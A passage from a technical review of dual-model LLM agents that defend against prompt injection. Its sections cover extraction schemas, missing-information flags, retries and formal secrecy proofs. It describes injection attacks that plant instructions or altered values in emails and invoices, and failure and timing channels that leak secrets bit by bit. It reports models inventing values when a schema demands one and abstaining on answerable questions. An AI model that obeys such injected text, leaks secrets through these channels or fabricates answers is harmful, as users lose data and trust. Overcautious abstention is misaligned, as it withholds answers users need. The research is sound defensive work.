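Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason before formatting their answers. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely, then convert their answers to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two. Letting the models reason in a hidden scratchpad improved 43 but worsened 11. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) applied the constraint only after the model had written a free draft. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% on arithmetic, compared with 15.2% under ordinary constrained decoding.

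A dual-model agent could use this method without exposing its planner to anything new. The quarantined model writes the draft, the controller keeps it hidden, and only the final value goes into a variable. This requires a second call and roughly twice as many tokens.

Drafting would matter most if the quarantined model were a smaller one, a setup the CaMeL paper suggests. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies answers that fit the schema but contain wrong values as the main concern for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, since fitting the schema may use a larger share of their capacity.

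Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, three of which were extraction. Eight of the 70 unconstrained answers broke the schema, but none did with either constrained-decoding engine. Without the constraint, two models returned the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. The constraint forced them to write numbers, and all the values were then correct. A controller that converted the text to numbers would have achieved the same result.

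Other errors remained. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### From benchmark questions to untrusted text

Most of these experiments used mathematics and puzzles, which need several steps of reasoning. Finding Bob's address needs very little reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect that simple extraction may show smaller losses. They also warn against applying their results to function calling, where the constraint restricts the content of the answer as well as its format. Many extraction calls restrict content in this way, including any that ask for a Boolean or a choice from a list.

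Constrained decoding prevents few of the errors that capable models make. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors were wrong values in valid answers, which constrained decoding would not prevent unless the schema happened to exclude those values.

Long input seems to be less of a problem than long output. The credit agreements in *ExtractBench* averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields to extract. The four models that could read them got more than 80% of the fields right in prompt mode, and three of them also did so with structured output. An agent that asks for one value from a long email thread is therefore unlikely to have trouble with the format, though it may still get the wrong value.

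None of the experiments on answer quality included an attacker. Constrained decoding stops an injection from putting a paragraph of instructions into a Boolean field, but a schema check would also reject that paragraph. Neither prevents an attacker from changing the field's value from `false` to `true`.

An attacker can also alter the text before any model reads it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes office documents whose extracted text differs from what a person sees on the page. One invoice displays a total of $1,000, but the software extracts 1,000,000. Both are valid numbers, so a schema that requires a number would accept either. In another document, a pump's limit of 80 psi is visible on the page but missing from the extracted text. The test prompt lets the model reply "not stated", but a schema that required a number would force it to invent a limit.

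No published study appears to have run a dual-model agent on the same tasks with and without constrained decoding. The AgentDojo runs of FIDES did not use it, while SPA and the agents with hand-designed schemas always enforced the format. Comparing these systems would not isolate the effect of constrained decoding because they differ in too many other ways.

The closest experiment is in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), which tests a router, a model that chooses one of ten tools or none. The prompt is identical in all three conditions. In the first, the model can write up to 256 tokens. In the second, it must stop after one line. In the third, a mask restricts its first line to a list of tool names. The second condition separates the effect of having less room to explain from the effect of the mask. *Repair, Not Improvement* points out that a list of tool names is most likely to exclude the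 answer "no tool", just as the Boolean excluded "unknown".

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests that when an agent has both tools and an output schema, the mask may block the tokens the agent needs to call a tool. This wouldn't affect a quarantined model that only reads an email, but it could affect one like the bug-report reader described earlier, which searches a code repository before it returns a structured answer.

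FIDES would be a convenient agent for the missing experiment because its planner already specifies a type for every extraction call. A researcher would need to check the extracted values as well as utility. In the hotel task, for example, constrained decoding might force a model that couldn't find the rating to guess `true`, and the agent would book the room. If the actual rating was above 4, AgentDojo would count the task as solved.

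Constrained decoding might help the planner too. Costa and colleagues note that it can guarantee that a planner uses only the names of existing variables. That would prevent some of the confused variable names they found in failed runs, but the planner could still choose the variable containing Carol's address when it needed Bob's.

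## Studies of missing information and invented values

As the projector example showed, a schema with no "unknown" option can force the quarantined model to guess. CaMeL lets the model report that it lacks the information on any extraction call. This helps only if the model does so when the answer is missing and not when it is present.

### CaMeL's flag

The details of this mechanism come from second-hand accounts. According to Visual Summary's *CaMeL*, the quarantined model's answer includes a Boolean, `have_enough_information`. If the model sets this to false, the interpreter raises a `NotEnoughInformationError` and the program gets no value. In the example of Bob's reminder, the run would stop before the line that sends the email.

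The flag seems to apply to the whole answer. If the planner requests Bob's address and phone number in one call and the email gives only the address, a flag value of false would presumably mean the address is lost too. Allowing `null` in each field or requesting one value at a time would avoid this.

Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) notes that the quarantined model can tell the planner whether it has enough information but not what it needs. An explanation would often be useful, since a planner that learned Bob's address was in an attachment could open the attachment. But an injection could make the quarantined model tell the planner that it can get the address by forwarding the inbox to a "directory service". Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the same reason for not letting the quarantined model ask for more context. An attacker who controls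 only the yes-or-no flag can stop the task or let a bad value through, but can't send the planner a message.

A designer could let the quarantined model return slightly more than a flag, such as a choice between "not in the text", "several possible values" and "the text refers to another document". In the dual-model design from the vendor Archestra, the main agent asks multiple-choice questions over several rounds, and the quarantined model replies with an option number. Each reply reveals little, but ten rounds with three options each can carry almost 16 bits.

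The quarantined model may also be wrong about what is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models classified only 0.6% of incomplete logic problems as complete, but they were poor at judging how many facts were missing and at identifying which ones. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes a check in which the model repeatedly suggests what the text might lack, the software picks the consensus suggestion, and the model looks for that item in the text before deciding. A quarantined model could do all of this and return only the flag to the planner.

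### Three causes of the same report

A negative flag looks the same to the planner whatever caused it.

| Cause | Example | Could a better quarantined model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text lacks the fact | The user wants Bob's new phone number, but Bob writes that the phone hasn't arrived | No, the report is correct |
| The planner supplied the wrong text or too little context | Bob writes "same time as last week", and the planner passed on only this email | No, the planner has to add last week's email |
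| The model overlooks the fact | Bob's address is in a forwarded message at the bottom of the email | Yes |

Visual Summary lists 34 CaMeL failures on AgentDojo in eight classes, which gives some idea of how common these causes are. In five failures, the planner asked the quarantined model for data that wasn't in the text the planner had supplied. In three more, the quarantined model changed data it should have copied. The largest class, with 13 failures, came from tools whose output format the planner didn't know. None of the classes covers facts that the quarantined model overlooked.

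By this count, about a quarter of the 34 failures involved an extraction call, and a better quarantined model could have prevented perhaps three. The count needs caution because an agent that solves 77% of 97 tasks fails only about 22. The 34 failures must therefore include other runs or count some tasks twice.

A second result from the same account also suggests that overlooked facts did not cause many of the failures. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the planner, using the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as the quarantined model lowered utility by only about 1%. If overlooked facts were a common cause, a weaker model should have lowered it more. However, that difference is about one AgentDojo task, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Real inboxes are also probably harder to read than AgentDojo's invented ones.

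### The trade-off between two errors

| | The model returns a value | The model reports insufficient information |
|---|---|---|
| **The text contains the answer** | correct value, or a wrong one | false alarm |
| **The text doesn't contain the answer** | invented value | correct report |

A designer can usually reduce one of the two errors at the expense of the other. Suppose the quarantined model gives each value a confidence score, and the controller treats any value below a threshold as an insufficiency report. Of 100 extraction calls, 80 concern a fact that is in the text and 20 a fact that isn't. To keep the example simple, assume that the model never misreads a fact that is there. With invented numbers, two thresholds might compare like this:

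| Threshold | Invented values (20 calls) | False alarms (80 calls) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| High | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The high threshold causes more errors but far fewer invented values. If an invented value does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 10*c* + 2 at the low threshold and 2*c* + 12 at the high one. The high threshold is therefore better when *c* exceeds 1.25, and sending a document to the wrong person is surely more than 1.25 times as bad as not sending it.

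The high threshold is harder to justify if the planner rarely requests missing facts. With the same error rates but only 5 missing facts in 100 calls, it prevents 2 invented values and adds about 12 false alarms. An invented value would then have to be about six times as harmful as a false alarm for the high threshold to be worthwhile.

AgentDojo's all-or-nothing score doesn't reflect this difference in harm, and an invented value will sometimes be right by chance. A developer who tuned an agent for utility alone would therefore tend to set the threshold too low.

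### How often models invent values

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers were not in the text provided. In the main test, each model read a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people reacted. The model answered in free text, in a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or `null` in every field, or in one that required a concrete value. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

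| Model | Free text | Schema with a way out | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in all 40 trials) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results show how much the planner's choice of schema can matter. The model was almost perfectly honest when the schema let it report a lack of evidence, but it always invented a value when the schema required one. In a smaller test, Usman also told the models not to infer people's sentiment. GPT-5.5 still invented a value every time the schema required one, so a planner can't rely on a warning in the question to make up for a schema that leaves no way to report missing evidence.

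Some of the other rates probably overstate how often models invent values in ordinary extraction. Usman counts any claim about the crowd's mood as invented, but a reader might reasonably take 12,400 likes as a sign of approval. Sonnet invented a reaction in 98% of its free-text answers, so the structured format did not cause its errors.

A second test, closer to what a quarantined model does, used 20 customer support tickets with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it could indicate that information was missing, but when the schema required it to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, it made one up for all 20 tickets. For the required quotation from the customer, it wrote "no quote available" or something similar, which is accurate, but an agent might paste that text into a letter.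 With the transcript included, all four models filled in every field correctly.

Models also fill in missing information with the most common value. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial questions, researchers removed the user's tax residency from a profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled the field with "resident" in all 15 runs in which it read the profile. Such an error is harder to notice than a strange value because the default is correct for most people.

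Older work found the same weakness in free text. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues used 20 datasets to measure how often 20 models declined to answer questions with no definite answer. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning did 24% worse on average than the versions without it, and often made up the missing context even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models show signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but answer it anyway. These models are now old, and GPT-5.5, which also reasons before it answers, chose to abstain every time in Usman's main test.

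Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models were usually right when they declined to answer. This may not hold for an inbox if fewer of the requested facts are missing there. Suppose a model reports 60% of missing facts and wrongly reports 3% of the facts that are present as missing. In a test with equal numbers of both, 95% of its reports are correct. If only 5 in 100 requested facts are missing, about half of its reports are wrong.

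### A separate flag or a null in each field

The behavior of Usman's open-weight models might suggest that small models are unsuited to the quarantined role. Five of them also answered under constrained decoding that allowed "insufficient evidence" or `null`. In 200 answers, they never used either value for the people's sentiment, the themes of the replies or the sample reaction. Allowing "unknown" fixed the earlier projector example but made no difference here.

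A study with a design closer to CaMeL's had almost the opposite result. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Constrained decoding forced every response to include a field with the value "answer" or "abstain", which works much like CaMeL's flag. When no passage contained the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain in that case, they answered at most 1% of the time.

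Two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also appear in Usman's study, where they invented a reaction every time. A small model may find it easier to make a separate decision than to put `null` in a field that seems to require content. But the questions also differed. A passage either names the singer of a song or doesn't, whereas it's tempting to guess a crowd's mood from a number of likes. Bob's address is more like the singer's name. Running both formats on the same questions would show which difference matters.

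Llama and Qwen answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence even without the instruction to abstain, so that instruction is probably not the main reason for Setiawan's result. By contrast, *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often invented an answer when the retrieved text was insufficient, and that they abstained less with retrieved text than without it. An email that mentions Bob but not his address could similarly lead a quarantined model to invent the address.

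### The price of caution

Setiawan's study is unusual in measuring both errors on the same questions. Telling the models to abstain when the text was insufficient reduced invented answers from about 6% to 0.3%, averaged over the three models and two datasets. Most of this reduction came from one model on one dataset.

But the models also abstained more often on questions they could answer. When two of the five passages were irrelevant but the answer was still there, this rate rose from 2.2% to 8.7%, and asking the models to reason about the evidence first raised it to 11.5%. With only relevant passages, the instruction made the models withdraw 378 answers, 173 of which had been correct.

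False alarms, where a system leaves a field empty although the paper has the answer, also become more common when the system divides the reading among several calls. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), Arda, Yavuz and colleagues had models read papers about datasets and fill in 30 fields for each, such as the dataset's licence and who labelled the data. Human annotators found that the papers had no answer for 27.7% of the fields. A single call that read the whole paper left empty 2.4% of the responsible-AI fields that the papers did document, while four agentic designs left 10.9% to 14.8% of them empty.

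Arda and colleagues then examined 117 answers from the agentic designs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Design | How it works | Documented fields left empty | Commonest error in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Specialists | five calls read the whole paper and fill in different fields | 10.9% | field left empty (13 of 30) |
| Locator-Extractor | each call sees only selected passages | 12.9% | incomplete answer (13 of 30) |
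| ReAct | the model chooses its own steps and tools | 13.4% | field left empty (15 of 30) |
| Triage + Critique | fills in only what the paper states explicitly, then checks supporting quotations | 14.8% | field left empty (13 of 27) |

The sample contains only answers that scored worse than the single call's answer for the same field, so it shows how these designs did worse, but not how common each error is overall.

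Triage + Critique sets a high threshold for keeping long answers. To guard against invented values, it deletes any long answer whose supporting quotation it can't find in the paper. It also left more documented fields empty than any of the other three systems. Locator-Extractor, which had the lowest overall score of the four, resembles a planner that supplies too little context.

For 5 of the 13 fields that Parallel Specialists left empty, another call had found the information and put it under a different heading. For one dataset, the call responsible for describing the annotators left its field empty, although two other fields contained the information that they were graduate and undergraduate students. Dual-model agents could have the same problem, and a planner that can't read the stored values would have no way to notice it.

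The answer key may favour the single call's way of filling in the fields, because the annotators worked from drafts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written with the same prompt. Many of the fields also require a summary of several passages, which makes them harder to extract than an email address. A false alarm rate above 10% is therefore probably too pessimistic for a typical extraction call.

### When the text contains a wrong answer

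The flag offers little protection against false information. In another part of his experiment, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as a different singer's name. The models should have abstained, but even when instructed to, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those responses repeated the planted answer. Checking only whether the passage contained enough information would not have revealed the problem, because the passage did contain an answer.

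Setiawan also had the models answer each question from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This lowered the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%, but when given correct passages, they abstained on about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

The same check couldn't protect Bob's address, because the model has no memory of it. If an attacker plants a different address in the email, the quarantined model can correctly report that it has enough information. CaMeL's policy on recipients would then have to stop the message.

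## What retries and repair recover, and what they reveal to the planner

When an extraction call fails, an agent can retry it unchanged, retry it with the error message attached, correct the output with fixed rules, or have the planner change its request.

| Remedy | Failures it can fix | Failures it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling again | chance errors, such as a missing comma or an unnecessary refusal | a mistake the model makes every time, or a fact missing from the text |
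| Asking again with the validation error | a broken rule that the model can follow once it knows about it, such as a length limit | a fact missing from the text |
| Repair by fixed rules | code fences, renamed fields, numbers written as text | a truncated answer, or a value the model never returned |
| A new question, schema or text from the planner | the wrong email, an ambiguous question, a schema that doesn't permit `null` | a fact that no available text contains |

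The controller can resample, re-prompt and repair the output without passing any information to the planner. But the planner needs a signal that an error occurred before it can rewrite its request, and an attacker's email may have caused that error.

A retry also needs a trigger, and a wrong value that fits the schema doesn't provide one. If the quarantined model returns Bob's old address, the controller accepts it. Price and colleagues built extra checks for wrong values into HUGO-CS, their dataset of cold-spray experiments. Their software flags physically implausible values and any result more than three standard deviations from the dataset's mean. They also use a separate prompt to have the model only count the experiments in a paper, which is easier than extracting them. Extracting far fewer records than that count suggests that some are missing.

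Such checks can raise false alarms. One flagged sample stretched by 60.3% before breaking, while similar samples averaged 4.7%, but the figure was correct. An agent that reads a single email has no dataset to compare it with. It could still reject a meeting room for 12,000 people, but it would accept a wrong address that looked plausible.

### How much another attempt helps

Some calls can't succeed however often the agent repeats them, for example because the planner supplied the wrong email. Let *d* be the share of such calls. If every other call fails with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, the probability that a call still fails after *r* attempts is

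*P*(call fails) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*^*r*

The table uses *d* = 3% and *p* = 5%, and assumes that a task's five calls fail independently of one another.

| Attempts allowed | Calls that fail | Five-call tasks that fail | Average attempts per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 33.6% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 15.2% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 14.1% | 1.32 |

A second attempt more than halves the failure rate, but a third lowers it by only another 0.2 percentage points. Further attempts gain almost nothing because almost none of the remaining calls can succeed.

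A developer can look for this pattern in an agent's logs. With these numbers, the second attempt succeeds on 59% of the calls that failed once, but the third succeeds on only 7% of those that failed twice. If *d* were zero, each retry would succeed on 95% of the remaining calls. A sharp fall in the success rate from one retry to the next therefore suggests that the fault lies in the schema, the question or the text, and that the agent should stop resampling.

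Real calls can fall between these categories. A badly formatted email might cause 60% of attempts to fail, in which case a fourth or fifth attempt would still be worthwhile. Retrying also requires some randomness in sampling. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt will normally produce the same failed answer.

The formula counts any accepted answer as a success, even if it is invented. Suppose the schema requires Bob's phone number, but the email doesn't contain one. On each attempt, the quarantined model has a 20% chance of making one up; otherwise it declines, which breaks the schema and triggers a retry. The chance of getting an invented number is 20% after one attempt, 49% after three and 89% after ten. More retries therefore make it more likely that the controller accepts a wrong phone number instead of detecting a failure.

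A schema that permits `null` avoids this if the controller accepts `null` immediately. Retrying after a `null` might recover a number that the model overlooked, but it also gives the model another chance to invent one.

### Measured recovery

In Verma's study of structured output, the software sent failed answers back to the model with the validation error. All of Claude Haiku 4.5's calls failed at first because of code fences, but about 95% eventually succeeded. The other 24 calls kept exceeding a length limit even though the model received an error message describing the problem, so in practice they belonged to *d*.

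Retries were a wasteful way to handle fenced answers, since removing the fences would have fixed nearly half of these answers without a second call. Each retry normally resends the source text with the failed answer and the error.

Garby and colleagues applied the same method to a planner's code. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a factorial function in their new programming language and returned the parser's error message after each failure. The third attempt parsed. They suggest that constrained decoding could make such retries unnecessary by making every answer follow the language's grammar.

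Price and colleagues repaired outputs with fixed rules, and had people make the repairs where the rules failed. One rule fills in omitted fields. The schema has fields for whether the experimenters used certain optional processes, and further fields for the details of each. If the model answers "no" and leaves out the details, the software marks them as empty. Another is the renaming rule described earlier, which requires a similarity score of at least 0.8. The researchers inspected the results and found no wrong matches above that threshold.

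Renaming fixed the output for 36 papers, which contained 78 experiments. The output for another 40 papers still broke the schema, and the software couldn't parse the output for 37 more. Renaming therefore repaired about a third of these 113 failures, not counting any papers that the omitted-field rule fixed on its own.

People relabelled the remaining 77 papers by hand. Manual extraction took an average of 91 minutes per paper, so the 36 automatic repairs saved about 55 hours. The model took 2.4 minutes per paper, so rerunning it on the 37 unparseable cases would have taken about an hour and a half. Price and colleagues didn't rerun it because they thought re-extraction would add complexity and errors. Some of the unparseable answers had also hit the output limit and would probably have hit it again.

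The manual work showed a risk of automatic repair. Eight of the 40 papers whose output still broke the schema contained no new cold-spray results, yet the model had extracted 68 experiments from them. A more aggressive rule might have corrected the format and kept all 68, removing a useful warning that the content was wrong too.

Many content failures give no such warning. In a random sample of 20 papers that none of the checks had flagged, 8 of the model's 77 extracted experiments matched no real record, and 11 of the 80 real experiments were missing. Most of the unmatched records contained real measurements, but the model had grouped them wrongly or taken them from earlier papers.

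An agent's controller could use the same renaming rule, but it should query the model again when the match is ambiguous. For example, if a schema requires `address_1` and `address_2` and the model returns only `address`, both missing names match equally well.

Rewriting by the planner is harder to evaluate. Figures from Hu and colleagues suggest that allowing CaMeL ten planning attempts instead of three recovers around 4 percentage points of utility, but the extra attempts let the planner correct mistakes anywhere in its program, not only in its extraction calls. Garby and colleagues point out that restarting a program can also repeat actions. If a CaMeL program fails after sending Bob's reminder, the next attempt may send it again.

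### What an error message tells the planner

Suppose the planner sees the result of every attempt, which is either success or one of three errors: unparseable output, a schema violation or an insufficiency report. The call ends at the first success or after three attempts. Of the 40 possible histories, 1 ends in success on the first attempt, 3 on the second and 9 on the third, while 27 contain no success. Each call can therefore reveal at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits to the planner.

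| What the planner sees | Possible results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the call succeeded | 2 | 1 bit |
| Success, or the type of the last error | 4 | 2 bits |
| The result of every attempt | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| The full text of each error | no fixed number | no fixed limit |

If the retries stay inside the quarantined component, the planner receives only one bit, which indicates whether extraction succeeded. A second bit would identify the type of the last error, which is probably enough for the planner to choose between loosening the schema and looking for another email. The full retry history adds little useful information.

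Full error messages are much more dangerous because validation software often quotes the value it rejected. If an injection makes the quarantined model return "Forward the inbox to this address" in a number field, the error message might repeat that sentence, and the planner would then read the attacker's instruction. CaMeL censors the errors its planner sees, but Garby and colleagues observe that this gives no formal guarantee.

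Retries that the planner can't see still take time. Anyone who can time the call may be able to tell whether it succeeded on the first, second or third attempt or failed altogether, and these four outcomes can reveal up to 2 bits. Dongol proves that timing can leak information in a related design, where the user approves the exact contents of every message. An attacker who sees only the messages and their order learns nothing extra from an injection, but one who also sees when each message is sent can learn whether a secret matches the approved reply.

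### What an attacker can do with a few bits

With 40 possible histories, an attacker can only choose among messages the designer wrote. None of them is an instruction to forward the inbox, and the attacker can't add one. Even five calls with full histories carry fewer than 27 bits, about as much as four characters of ordinary text.

The attacker can still exploit the planner's reaction. In the password-reset trace described earlier, the extraction call failed and the planner opened the email to read the link itself. An attacker only has to make the extraction fail to get a planner like this to read an email. The failure signal is only one bit, but it leads the planner to read text that the attacker can make as long as they like. Policy checks can block some of the actions that follow, but only after the planner has read the text.

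Failures can also leak secrets. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice if the account can cover it, and the planner passes the invoice and the bank balance to the quarantined model in one call. The invoice contains an injected instruction to return broken output if the balance exceeds £10,000. If the planner responds to errors by asking the supplier for a clearer invoice, the supplier learns that the balance is above £10,000, even if the planner's message doesn't mention it.

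Repeated attempts can reveal more of a secret. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal it. Garby and colleagues describe such a channel in CaMeL, where the interpreter tracks secrets but the ordinary retry loop around it doesn't. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program outside the interpreter can learn one bit by observing the result. It can then run more attempts, each designed to reveal the next bit, until it has the whole secret. Limiting attempts therefore improves security as well as saving money.

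Keeping secrets and untrusted text in separate extraction calls would prevent the supplier's attack, because the call that processes the invoice would not include the balance. However, some tasks need both in the same call, such as drafting a reply to a stranger from the user's notes.

### Which guarantees survive the feedback

Formal security proofs differ on whether a planner's reaction to an error counts as a leak. Costa and colleagues prove that their design can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secret data into a place where an attacker can read it. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an attacker infers from the agent's choice of actions, so the leak to the supplier doesn't violate it if the planner's message contains no secret data. They chose this weaker property because a stricter one would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has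 read a secret.

Dongol uses a stricter test called relative security. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same policy, but whose model never obeys injected text. The agent fails if an injection makes it reveal something that no input could make the reference agent reveal. A calendar assistant can pass even if it tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free, since the reference agent does the same.

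In Dongol's Tagged Branch case, the quarantined model answers a question using the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. CaMeL-style tags mark data derived from the notes as private, and the policy forbids sending private data. Both numbers pass this check because they are constants in the plan. An injection can still make the answer depend on the notes, so the number reveals a fact about them, and the agent fails the test. A plan that branched on whether an extraction call succeeded could leak in the same way.

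CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol leaves verifying strict mode to future work.

If the plan tries to send the quarantined model's answer itself, the policy always blocks the message, even when the answer is legitimate. Dongol proves that the agent then passes however the model behaves. A retry loop hidden inside the quarantined component is just another way of producing that answer, so the proof should cover it too, as long as the attacker can't measure how long it takes. The proof fails if the attacker can see the contents of a blocked message, for instance in an error log, but seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless.

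Dongol's results apply to plans that a trusted planner finalizes before the agent reads any untrusted text. Such a plan can include a branch for failed calls. If the planner rewrites the plan after an error, the results no longer apply, because the reference agent has no fixed plan to follow.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in their language, LLMbda, including code that a model generates during the run. If LLMbda labels a result as trusted, untrusted text can't have influenced it except by preventing the program from finishing. They also bound that influence. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one email and 8% with another, the statistical distance between the trusted results (0 if they are identically distributed, 1 if they share no possible values) is at most 0.05, the average of the two failure rates.

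An agent that stops after a failed extraction therefore keeps this guarantee. An agent that reacts to the failure also keeps it, but everything it does because of the failure, including any retry, becomes untrusted, and tools such as `send_money` will not act on it.

Garby and colleagues say that CaMeL's normal tracking can miss such an influence. In their example, a program changes a variable only on a branch that depends on a secret. If the run skips that branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value reveals the skip. Error-handling code often has this structure. For example, a program might set `found` to true and change it to false only if the extraction call fails.

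The banking agent Randori retries before it touches any real data. The planner writes a program, tests it on artificial data and corrects it until it runs. The program gets access to the user's account and files only after that. An attacker can't influence the errors from these practice runs, so the planner can read them safely. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 32 for CaMeL without policy checks, though the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

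Practice runs mainly fix the planner's mistakes, such as misspelling a field name or passing a tool the wrong kind of value. They do little for extraction failures caused by the text itself, because they can't reveal that Bob's real email has no phone number.

To act on real feedback, an LLMbda program has to endorse it, explicitly relabelling an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't remove a value's secrecy label. In the supplier example, the error comes from a call that read the bank balance, so the error would remain secret after endorsement. A policy against sending secret-dependent messages to outsiders would then block the request for a clearer invoice.

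Endorsement still lets an attacker influence what the agent does. A program can limit this influence by endorsing only values from a fixed list. A choice among four values, for example, passes at most 2 bits. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for this construction.

Randori endorses much more than error codes. When a user asks it to pay a bill described in a file, it endorses the account number and the amount, which no short list can contain. Bob's new address poses the same problem, because any list short enough to limit an attacker would probably leave it out. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 runs instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5. With endorsement, 2 of 423 attacks succeeded in the cases where the agent's own plan could serve the attacker, both by replacing the contents of a payment file.
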